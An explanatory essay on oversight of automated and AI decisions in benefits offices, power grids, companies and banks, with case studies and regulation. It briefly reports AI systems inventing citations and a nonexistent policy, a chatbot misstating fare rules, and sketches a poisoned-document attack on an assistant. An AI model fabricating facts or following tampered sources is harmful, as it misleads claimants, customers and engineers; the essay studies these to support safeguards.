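Australia's best-known failure of automated benefit decisions, the scheme known as Robodebt, involved no machine learning. The government began it in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

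The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered whole years. Income averaging divided the yearly figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one. For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other half. Under a simplified benefit rule, he would receive A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150.

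| While he was claiming | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,625 |

He received A$7,150 and was entitled to all of it, but averaging gives him a debt of A$5,525. The method is accurate for someone whose income never varies, so a test on people with steady jobs would have found few errors. It produces errors for people who move in and out of work, who are much more likely to claim unemployment benefits. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

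*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, and quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

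The government had plenty of warning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. Officials ignored advice that this might be illegal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal had rejected averaging in many individual appeals. The rulings presumably helped the people who appealed, but the government kept using averaging on everyone else.

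A federal court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The following year, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims and cancelled every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefits in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to them. For more than a decade, it treated many parents as fraudsters over missing paperwork or small unpaid contributions to childcare costs. Parents often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, even if the mistake involved only a few hundred. The usual estimate is about 26,000 affected parents, though later counts are higher.

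From 2013 the administration also used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine. The model gave each application a score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise it. Staff did not learn why an application had scored high, so they could not tell that nationality had contributed. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

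In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of several hundred families, and a legal adviser inside the administration wrote that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate them. The country's highest administrative court nevertheless kept accepting the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

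### What carries over to language models

Neither affair involved a general-purpose model. Robodebt used a fixed calculation that anyone could have checked by hand, and the Dutch system produced a risk score for one task. A more capable model would not have made either policy lawful, because officials had decided to demand money on weak evidence. A language model might have been better than income averaging at detecting from payslips that a person had earned nothing while claiming benefits. The two affairs are therefore better evidence of what governments do with automated mistakes than of how often AI systems make them.

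Both governments were slow to recognise their mistakes, partly because the people affected were poor and dealt with the state one at a time. The benefits office would face the same difficulty with a language model. If a fault affects 1,000 families and 2% of them appeal over a year, several caseworkers will share 20 appeals, and each may correct the few she sees without realising that they have a common cause. The office should record the cause of every successful appeal and look for repeats, then search for other families with the same problem.

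Both governments also made citizens prove their innocence. Someone the Australian government contacted in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010. Community Legal Centres Australia describes people who could not respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. A language model could make this problem worse by writing thousands of fluent, personal letters about suspected overpayments at almost no cost, when each letter might take a claimant days to answer. An office can prevent this by requiring a caseworker to have evidence for a debt before it sends a letter.

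Officials may find warnings about a language model easier to dismiss than warnings about Robodebt. Robodebt's income averaging worked the same way every year, so a critic's worked example from 2016 was still valid in 2019. If someone complains about a rented model, the office can reply that the provider has since updated it, and the critic can't rerun the old version to check whether the update fixed the fault.

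Compensation would be harder to organise too. The Australian government was able to cancel every averaged debt at once because averaging was an identifiable step in the calculation. If a language model had misread a certain kind of covering letter for six months, the office would first have to find the families who had sent one. Without the saved letters and answers, it might have to reopen every claim from that period.

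### The report with invented references

Generative AI did play a part in a smaller Australian embarrassment. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The review, published on 4 July 2025, found widespread problems with the system, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

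The review also cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). A welfare academic spotted the errors. A media enquiry, included in correspondence on the DEWR website, passed on the academic's concerns, and the department then demanded an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day.

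Deloitte corrected the references in a new version dated 26 September, according to a note in the report that Willison quotes. Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter on 14 October. It refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000 (around 22%), a department spokesperson told CFO Dive.

The review may have been right about the penalty system despite its false references, but anyone who wanted to use its findings to challenge a penalty had to check which parts they could rely on. Deloitte's errors were discovered because the report was public and a specialist read it. A benefits letter, however, goes to one person, who probably can't tell whether the regulation it cites exists.

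### What the rules require when a model changes

In the United States, the main rules on AI for federal agencies come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces them to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The Biden administration wrote the first version, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 but kept the idea of minimum practices for managing risk.

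OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. The memo presumes that AI used in this way to decide benefit claims or detect benefit fraud is high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before using it, have their impact assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system, and give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". They had until April 2026 to comply.

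Agencies must also monitor these systems for changes after deployment, and their impact assessments must include plans for reassessment after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as an update, or a change in how the agency uses the system, that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency usually can't know whether an update meets this definition until it runs its regression set on the new version.

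The memorandum has some large gaps. It exempts small pilots, although an agency must apply the practices to them where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt. An agency could argue that a system that only sorts claims isn't the principal basis for any decision, even if the sorting determines who waits.

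OMB's companion memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers contracts. It applies to purchases that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts renewed after that date. Suppliers must let agencies test a system regularly, and agencies should test it on data the supplier can't see. But OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier go back to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider asking for notice of new features. The benefits office would want all of these terms in its contract, because without notice of changes, regular testing might reveal a bad update months late. Agencies have to decide whether their contracts should require contractors to disclose their own use of AI, as in Deloitte's case.

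Canada's rules cover more kinds of system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes simple rule-based systems if they replace or assist an official's judgement, and lists sorting applications by machine-defined criteria as an example. The directive therefore covers the benefits office's system even when a caseworker makes the final decision. It would probably have covered Robodebt too, since averaging replaced an official's assessment of a person's income. But the directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit, so a case like the Dutch one could fall outside it.

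The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that a department must review and update its published impact assessment after a change to what a system does or where the department uses it. The guide gives examples of what counts as a change, although they were written to decide when systems from before April 2020 come under the directive. Upgrading a system's analytical abilities counts, but security patches, a straightforward move to another host and retraining that doesn't significantly affect the system's abilities do not. The audit of Llama services suggests that moving a language model to another host can change its answers, so excluding such moves is less reasonable for language models than for older software.

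The directive also comes closest to making old decisions reproducible. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department that uses proprietary software to receive and keep every released version, and to retain the right to test it for an audit or court case. A department could do this with a purchased program, but the provider of a rented language model is unlikely to hand over its weights, and it's unclear how the department should comply without them. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

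The UK relies more on guidance. Its AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for public bodies (UK Government, 2025). Under these principles, people should validate high-risk decisions, and teams should test a tool before deployment, check it regularly in use, and know how to monitor it for drift and update it. The principles don't specify which tests an updated model must pass before it is used again. Departments' transparency records describe each tool only in general, so a claimant probably couldn't use one to find out which version sorted her claim.

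The European Union's AI Act will place duties on "deployers", its term for organisations that use AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of these duties for high-risk systems, says deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and tell people when AI has helped to make a decision about them. Public authorities must also register the systems they use. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

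If a change to the model substantially modifies the system, the supplier is mainly responsible for having it assessed again. The deployer has to keep monitoring the system and follow any new instructions. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and to update that assessment when it goes out of date. Deployers have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short for decisions about benefits. Robodebt sent people demands about payments from several years earlier, and an office that deleted its logs after six months could not have explained how it had decided those payments.

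None of these duties for benefit systems applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European benefits office has to rely on data protection law and its country's rules on giving reasons for decisions and on appeals.

### The case for using AI in these decisions

Waiting for a decision also harms people. Suppose the office's seven caseworkers can read 1,000 claims a week and a recession raises the number of new claims to 1,200. After ten weeks, 2,000 claims are waiting and every new claimant waits an extra two weeks. If a system could approve the simplest 30% of claims, the caseworkers would have only 840 new ones to read each week and could clear the backlog in about three months. Audit times fell with Brazil's Alice system, which gives some idea of how large the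 savings can be.

Human decisions can also be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. An update that changed how a system handled 8% of claims would be a small injustice by comparison. The office can also test a system for prejudice by running the same claim under different names, which is much harder to do with a caseworker who remembers earlier claims.

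Consistency helps only if the system's decisions are right, so the office could let it make only decisions that are easy to correct. The system could approve claims, but only caseworkers could refuse one, reduce a payment or demand money back. The office would lose some money if the system wrongly approved a claim, whereas a wrong refusal could leave a family unable to pay its rent.

Some wrong approvals would still become debts if the office found them later and asked for the money back. At an error rate of 2%, the system would overpay about seven of the 360 claims it approved each week. The office could promise in advance not to reclaim an overpayment from anyone who had given correct information. It would also need to compare waiting times between groups. If the system rarely approved claims from people with foreign names, those families would wait longer for their money, even though the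 system had not refused their claims.

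## Critical infrastructure: limited authority and manual operation

The benefits office can restrict its AI system to decisions that are easy to correct, but the grid operator has few of these. A blackout stops trains and lifts at once, and nobody can reverse an electric shock. Engineers who run power networks and similar infrastructure therefore put much of their effort into limiting the damage a wrong instruction can cause, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

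### From the substation to the control room

Operational technology is the equipment and software that measures and controls physical processes. In a power network, it includes substation meters that measure current and voltage, and circuit breakers that connect or disconnect lines. Protective relays open a breaker within a fraction of a second when they detect a dangerous current. Other equipment sends readings to the control room every few seconds. Engineers there watch a diagram of the network, decide which breakers to open or close, and send the commands.

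The most detailed official advice on using AI in such places is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. The guidance uses a standard model that divides an industrial network into levels. The table applies that model to the grid operator.

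| Level | Grid operator's equipment | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Meters and breakers | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that run one substation | Detecting anomalies, balancing load |
| 2 and 3: supervision | The control room and its records | Spotting early faults, planning maintenance, advising engineers |
| 4 and 5: business systems | Office and planning computers | Improving workflows, analysing exported data |

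According to CISA, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, while large language models usually run in the business systems. A language model that advised the control room on switching would therefore be closer to the equipment than most language models are.

AI can affect the network by forecasting demand, warning of faults, advising engineers or controlling equipment directly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers forecasting and real-time recommendations. ERCOT considers it proven that these techniques improve decisions during operations. That is an operator's view of machine learning in general, and it provides little evidence about how well a language model would plan switching.

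Even a fairly accurate fault detector can waste a lot of the engineers' time. Suppose the operator has 1,000 transformers, of which two develop a fault in a given month. A model that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy transformers would produce about ten false warnings and two real ones. CISA advises operators to make this comparison because false alarms distract staff and can cause unnecessary shutdowns.

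### How a wrong forecast could black out a city

Suppose four identical lines carry power into a city and share the load equally. Each can safely carry 500 megawatts (MW). The operator wants to disconnect one for repair, and follows a common rule that the network must always be able to survive the sudden loss of one more line.

An AI system forecasts demand of 960 MW and recommends going ahead. The three remaining lines would carry 320 MW each. If lightning then disabled one of them, the other two would carry 480 MW each, which is within the limit.

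But the forecast is wrong, and demand is really 1,200 MW. The three lines carry 400 MW each, so no alarm sounds and the operators may not realise that their safety margin has gone. When lightning disables a line, the other two have to carry 600 MW each. If one of those overheats and disconnects, the last line has to carry all 1,200 MW, more than twice its limit, and the city loses power.

The engineers may have a chance to intervene between the lightning and the second failure. Suppose a line can carry 600 MW for 15 minutes before it overheats. The alarm takes one minute to appear, and the engineers take four to confirm that it is real, three to reach a supervisor, five to decide which customers to cut off, and three to cut them off and check the result. That adds up to 16 minutes, so the line overheats before they finish. A detector that raised the alarm in one second would save less than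 a minute, and the response would still be too late. In *SoK*, a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should measure the whole interval from the start of a problem to its effective containment.

Ordinary software has already contributed to a major blackout. In August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working without the operators noticing. Over the next two hours, three important power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The final collapse took about seven minutes and cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

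Thapa and colleagues argue that AI could make such failures spread faster and further, because automated systems act on one another's outputs and several operators may rent the same model. The idea is plausible, but they acknowledge that the evidence is sparse. They classified 157 of the 226 sources they kept after screening as relevant to new abilities to attack or defend infrastructure, and only 23 as relevant to failures spreading between systems. These figures show how much people have written on each subject, not how often attacks or failures have occurred.

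### Checking each proposal against physical limits

The main engineering answer is to let the AI system propose an action and have something simpler decide whether the action is allowed.

The grid operator first makes sure the AI system has no route to the breakers, so the operator won't discover later that its advisory software could reach the controls. The AI system receives copies of the readings from the control network through a one-way connection and produces a list of steps in a fixed format, such as "open breaker 14, then close breaker 22". CISA recommends sending data out this way so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the control network.

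A conventional program then tests the list. For the four lines, the rule is

T / (n − 2) ≤ L

where T is the total load, n is the number of lines and L is the limit on each. The 2 stands for the line under repair and the one that might fail. With four lines and a 500 MW limit, the program allows the repair only if the load is 1,000 MW or less. It uses the measured load as well as the forecast, so it would reject the repair at 1,200 MW however confident the AI system's explanation sounded.

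On a real network, the program would calculate the load on every line after each step of the plan, then repeat the calculation for the loss of each line in turn. A 20-step plan on a network of 100 lines would need about 2,000 calculations. The program must test the intermediate steps because a plan that ends safely can still overload a line partway through.

The same approach can limit an AI system that controls equipment directly. For example, a fixed controller might let a system that manages a large battery choose any output up to 50 MW and change it by no more than 10 MW a second. The controller would replace any command outside those limits with a standard setting.

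Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the harm it can cause. The measures include narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to undo changes. They recommend it as the default for infrastructure actions that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. They base this recommendation on a qualitative reading of the literature and did not compare accident rates with and without bounded deployment.

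A check of this kind can catch only the dangers that someone has written into it. For example, a plan that keeps every power line within its limits might still leave a hospital with a single power supply. The engineer who approves the plan has to consider dangers the check doesn't cover, so the display should show what the program tested as well as whether the plan passed.

### When the check shares a faulty sensor

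Suppose a fault in the meters where the four lines begin makes them report 960 MW when the real load is 1,200 MW. The AI system proposes the repair based on the 960 MW reading, the checking program allows it, and the engineer sees the same figure on the screen and approves. Neither check could have caught the error, because both relied on the faulty meters.

The operator needs a second, independent measurement. Meters at the city end of the lines would show about 1,180 MW, since the lines lose a little power. If the program blocks any plan when the two totals differ by more than 50 MW, it will catch the fault. CISA similarly recommends training staff to test AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

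Both sets of meters could still be wrong at once if a technician calibrated them with the same faulty instrument, or if all the readings pass through one computer.

A repair crew makes the simplest second check by testing the line for voltage, and then connects it to earth before anyone touches it. The test is needed because a breaker can stick in the closed position while its sensor reports it as open, and the AI system, the program and the control room may then all treat the line as dead.

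Documents can cause the same trouble as sensors. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on an AI assistant that looks up manuals, fault records and notes on the network's layout. The attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching step, and a hurried engineer accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. A checking program that relied on the altered notes would approve the step too. The operator should therefore give the checking program its own description of the network, which engineers update separately.

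### A shutdown system the AI cannot change

The protective relays work even if someone has approved a bad plan. They need their own sensors and power supply, and settings that the AI system can't alter. If an engineer wants to change those settings on the AI system's advice, the change should need separate approval, because a mistake could disable the protection that every other step depends on.

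Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such protection. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment an AI controls. The grid operator can justify the second arrangement much more easily, since engineers already know how to test a relay. CISA writes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can be unreliable and can invent information.

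Shutting down a power network is more complicated than shutting down a factory machine. A relay can protect an overloaded line by disconnecting it, but this pushes the load onto the next line. The operator can add an automatic rule that cuts off some customers first. If two lines with limits of 500 MW each were carrying 1,200 MW to a city, disconnecting 200 MW of demand would bring both lines down to their limits. A sixth of the city's demand would go unmet, but the rest of the city would keep its power.

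The operator also has to decide when to stop using the AI system. CISA recommends setting thresholds for a return to non-AI systems. The grid operator might go back when forecasts miss by more than 5% three times in a row, the two sets of meters disagree, or the model has changed without approval. It could then replace the AI forecasts with simple estimates based on similar days, and its engineers could use their prewritten standard switching plans or write new ones by hand. Any engineer on duty should be able to stop using the AI system without first proving that it is wrong.

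This is possible only if the AI system can be switched off separately from the rest of the product. CISA warns that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It advises buyers to ask for control over when AI features run and to find out whether the product works without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

### Systems that keep learning

A model that continues to learn is a particular problem for functional-safety engineers, because their tests apply only to the version they tested. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines the evidence that a function is safe, since the function's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers verified. A model can also learn so much from common conditions that it performs poorly in rare but critical ones. For example, a forecasting model retrained every night on ordinary evenings may become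 worse at predicting demand during an ice storm.

CISA recommends continuously refining models with new operational data and validating them in simulation before deployment. Although this seems to conflict with the other source, the grid operator can follow both by keeping the live version fixed, training a copy, testing the copy on old faults and in a simulator, and then deciding whether to replace the original.

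Established functional-safety standards offer little help with this. ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that they did not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. ISO and IEC have since been drafting a fuller specification. Its part on worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026. The proposed guidance part, *Artificial intelligence*, again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI.

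The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control, and stresses the difference between generative AI and older machine learning. Clear rules are easier to enforce than general principles. But a rule based only on the type of model could overlook what the model is allowed to control, since an older model that opens circuit breakers can do more damage than a language model that drafts maintenance reports.

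Separate protection, which Britain's nuclear guidelines already relied on with ordinary software, is especially useful when a provider can change the model. An update might make the AI system's proposals worse, but the checking program would still reject any that overloaded a line, and the relays would work as before. The operator should still run its regression set after the update, because bad proposals waste engineers' time and some harmful ones stay within the limits. However, the operator doesn't have to prove that the whole network is safe each time the model changes.

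### A crisis unlike the training data

Embodied AI is AI in machines that sense and act in the physical world, such as drones that inspect power lines. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that these systems are built to handle variation that past data can represent, but a crisis can combine failures in ways nobody has recorded. The system may then fail to act, repeat an old response that no longer fits, or behave erratically.

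They propose four kinds of human oversight for different tasks. A system could balance electrical load within milliseconds without a person if engineers have built in safeguards. A person would supervise predictive maintenance and could interrupt it. A person would have to approve each action to restore service or reroute power, and this kind of oversight fits the grid operator's switching adviser. In a large crisis, people would set the goals and limits for any AI system.

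The paper argues from law, technical standards and crisis research. It reports no measurements of how often AI systems fail in crises or whether these four arrangements help. CISA's guidance is voluntary expert advice and also includes no test of its recommendations.

The argument is still persuasive for the grid operator. If a storm brings down 30 lines, the network will be unlike any in the AI system's training examples. The checking program should be more reliable, because it uses physical laws that don't change during a storm. But it needs data on which lines are still standing, and the storm may have knocked out the meters too.

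People make mistakes too. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress narrows attention and makes misjudgements more likely, so they recommend simulation and exercises. The operator can also decide some questions before an emergency, such as whether hospitals or water pumps get power first.

### What manual operation can and cannot replace

Suppose the control room needs 60 switching plans a day for repairs and maintenance. If the AI system drafts them, an engineer takes ten minutes to review each one, so two engineers can finish them all in ten of their combined 16 working hours. Writing and checking a plan by hand takes 45 minutes, so without the AI system the two engineers could complete only 21 plans a day.

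The engineers would have to put urgent repairs first and postpone the other 39 jobs each day. After ten days, 390 jobs would be waiting. Once the system returned, the engineers could review up to 96 plans a day, 36 more than they normally need to, so clearing the backlog would take about 11 days. Meanwhile, a fault could occur that some of the postponed maintenance would have prevented.

To keep up by hand, the operator would need six engineers instead of two. It could give the other four different work and call them back in an emergency, which is cheaper than having them wait. CISA warns that staff can lose their manual skills, so those four would need regular practice.

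A monthly drill would disrupt work less than many managers might expect. The operator switches off the AI system for a day, and the two engineers on duty write plans by hand. They postpone 39 jobs, which they can clear in a little over a day once the system is back. If 12 engineers share the drills, each gets two days of practice a year. That may be too little for a skill they would need in a blackout, so the operator could add simulator sessions with false meter readings, broken communications and several faults at once. It should measure how long the engineers take to notice the problem and regain control.

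Manual operation has risks of its own. An engineer writing plans by hand at four in the morning may make more mistakes than the AI system, and changing methods during an emergency takes attention away from the emergency. Waiting for approval can also prolong an outage. If a fault cuts off 50,000 homes and approval adds eight minutes, the delay adds 400,000 home-minutes without power. The operator could let the system restore certain circuits automatically, as long as each plan passes the physical checks and a separate record confirms that no crew is working there.

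Some work can't be done manually. For example, nobody can adjust thousands of home batteries by hand every few seconds. If an AI system does this, the fallback has to be a simpler automatic controller, which may use the network less efficiently.

With all four lines in service and the same rule about losing one, the network can safely deliver 1,500 MW. Suppose the city's evening peak grows to 1,600 MW, and the AI system uses the batteries to bring it down to 1,450 MW. If the simpler controller can bring it down only to 1,550 MW, the operator will be 50 MW short whenever the AI system is unavailable on a busy evening. The operator could build another line, or pay factories to stop work for an hour when asked. It should arrange one of these before connecting the new customers, because afterwards the only quick remedy would be to cut some of them off.

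## Company decisions and the rules for bank models

The grid operator's relays will disconnect an overloaded line regardless of what the AI system has proposed. A company that acts on an AI forecast rarely has a similar automatic safeguard, so its losses depend mostly on the limits its managers set.

Companies use AI systems to set prices, recommend how much stock to order, judge whether borrowers will repay, answer customers and summarise documents for directors. An online retailer can correct a wrong price within hours, but it can't take back an order it has signed. Suppose its system forecasts sales of 10,000 heaters and its buyer orders that many at $30 each. If the retailer sells 6,000 and clears the rest at $10, it loses $80,000 on those 4,000 heaters, even if it fixes the model the day after ordering.

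### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. A model estimated what each home would sell for some months later, and Zillow bought it for cash, made light repairs and resold it. The company expected a thin margin on each sale, so even small forecasting errors mattered.

A buyer like this can lose money with a model that is right on average. Suppose it values 100 homes, each really worth $400,000. The model is $20,000 too high on half of them and $20,000 too low on the other half. Owners accept 60% of the high offers but only 20% of the low ones, so the company buys 30 homes for too much and 10 for too little. If e is the size of the error and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of high and low offers that owners accept, the average overpayment is

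e × (a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

This comes to $10,000 a home. A test on all 100 homes would show an average error of zero, because the problem arises only when owners can choose which offers to accept.

An error about the whole market is worse. If the company expects prices to rise 5% and they stay flat, every home it buys is worth $20,000 less than planned. This error doesn't average out over more homes, so ten times as many purchases produce ten times the loss.

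In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It owned about 9,800 homes at the time, so the write-down averaged roughly $31,000 per home. Zillow had also signed contracts to buy about 8,200 more, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it did not yet own. The home-buying segment lost $881 million in 2021.

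Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices, which he told shareholders was far greater than the company had expected. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had added to the model's prices, under a plan called Project Ketchup, to meet targets for the number of homes bought.

Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, took no comparable write-down that quarter, which suggests that the housing market alone doesn't explain the loss. But Opendoor lost more than $1 billion the next year, when interest rates rose, so Barton had good reason to doubt that anyone could forecast prices well enough. Both explanations may be partly right.

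A company can make such a dispute easier to settle by recording the model's figure and any human adjustment separately. If the model values a home at $400,000, a manager adds $15,000 to the offer, and the company later resells the home for $390,000, then $10,000 of the loss comes from the model's error and $15,000 from the manager's increase. A cap on the number of unsold homes would have limited Zillow's loss whichever explanation is correct.

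### Promises, purchases and loans

A company can also commit itself through what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

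In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal treated this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal added that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another.

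The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal did not establish what kind of software the chatbot used, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that, so a company that replaced its chatbot with a newer language model would have the same responsibility.

A software company lost customers in 2025 after a similar mistake. The coding tool Cursor kept logging users out when they switched computers. An AI support agent told one of them by email that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. Some users cancelled before the company apologised and said the logouts were probably a fault.

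Also in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to employees who argued for them, and ended with less money than it started with. Newer models did better in a later round. Anthropic could afford the mistakes because the shop's budget of about $1,000 effectively limited the model's authority.

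A lender's use of a credit model can be illegal even if the lender says nothing false about it. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not tested its lending models for unfair effects. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Testing how well the model predicted repayment might not have revealed the problem, because a variable can predict repayment and still be unlawful to use.

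### What directors remain responsible for

Suppose a board is deciding whether to buy another company. A language model has summarised a 300-page loan agreement and left out a clause that makes $40 million repayable when ownership changes. The directors approve the purchase after reading only the summary.

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's competence, and the company must have chosen any expert with care. This rule was written about people, so it is hard to apply to a language model. Directors would have a stronger defence if a finance chief had checked the summary against the agreement and signed it.

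Even then, some duties are hard to delegate. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court found that directors of the property group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Staff and auditors had also missed the mistake. The directors pointed to the volume and complexity of their papers, but the judge replied that a board can control the information it receives. A court might give the same answer to directors who use AI to shorten their papers. Directors can reduce this risk by asking which figures came from an AI system and who checked them, and by reading the main documents themselves before a very large commitment.

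### How banks manage their models

Banks have the most developed system for managing decisions that depend on models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set it out in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. They wrote the guidance for statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default.

A bank might use a model that predicts that 2% of its small-business borrowers will default within a year. The bank first records the model in an inventory, along with its purpose, owner and known weaknesses. The UK government has no such inventory for its AI tools.

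People who did not build the model then validate it. They examine its design and data, which regulators call evaluating its conceptual soundness, and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts about 200 defaults among 10,000 loans. If defaults are independent, chance would usually move that number by about 14 either way. A total of 260 would be too many to attribute to chance, but the cause could be a recession rather than a flaw in the model.

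Validators also need to provide what the regulators call "effective challenge". This requires enough expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to have it corrected. An analyst who finds that a price adjustment like Zillow's is losing money does not provide effective challenge if the sales manager can ignore her.

After approval, the bank keeps monitoring the model and limits its use. A limit reduces the losses from a bad model but makes the problem slower to detect. If each default costs the bank $12,000, the 60 unexpected ones cost $720,000. If the bank had let the model approve only 1,000 loans in its first year, the same error rate would have cost about $72,000. But the bank would then have seen about 26 defaults where it expected 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

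### What US regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They kept its provisions on model inventory, validation, challenge and monitoring. They expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act against a bank whose poor management of models makes it unsafe.

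The agencies also gave banks more freedom over how to validate models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it tells the relevant people about the limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on use.

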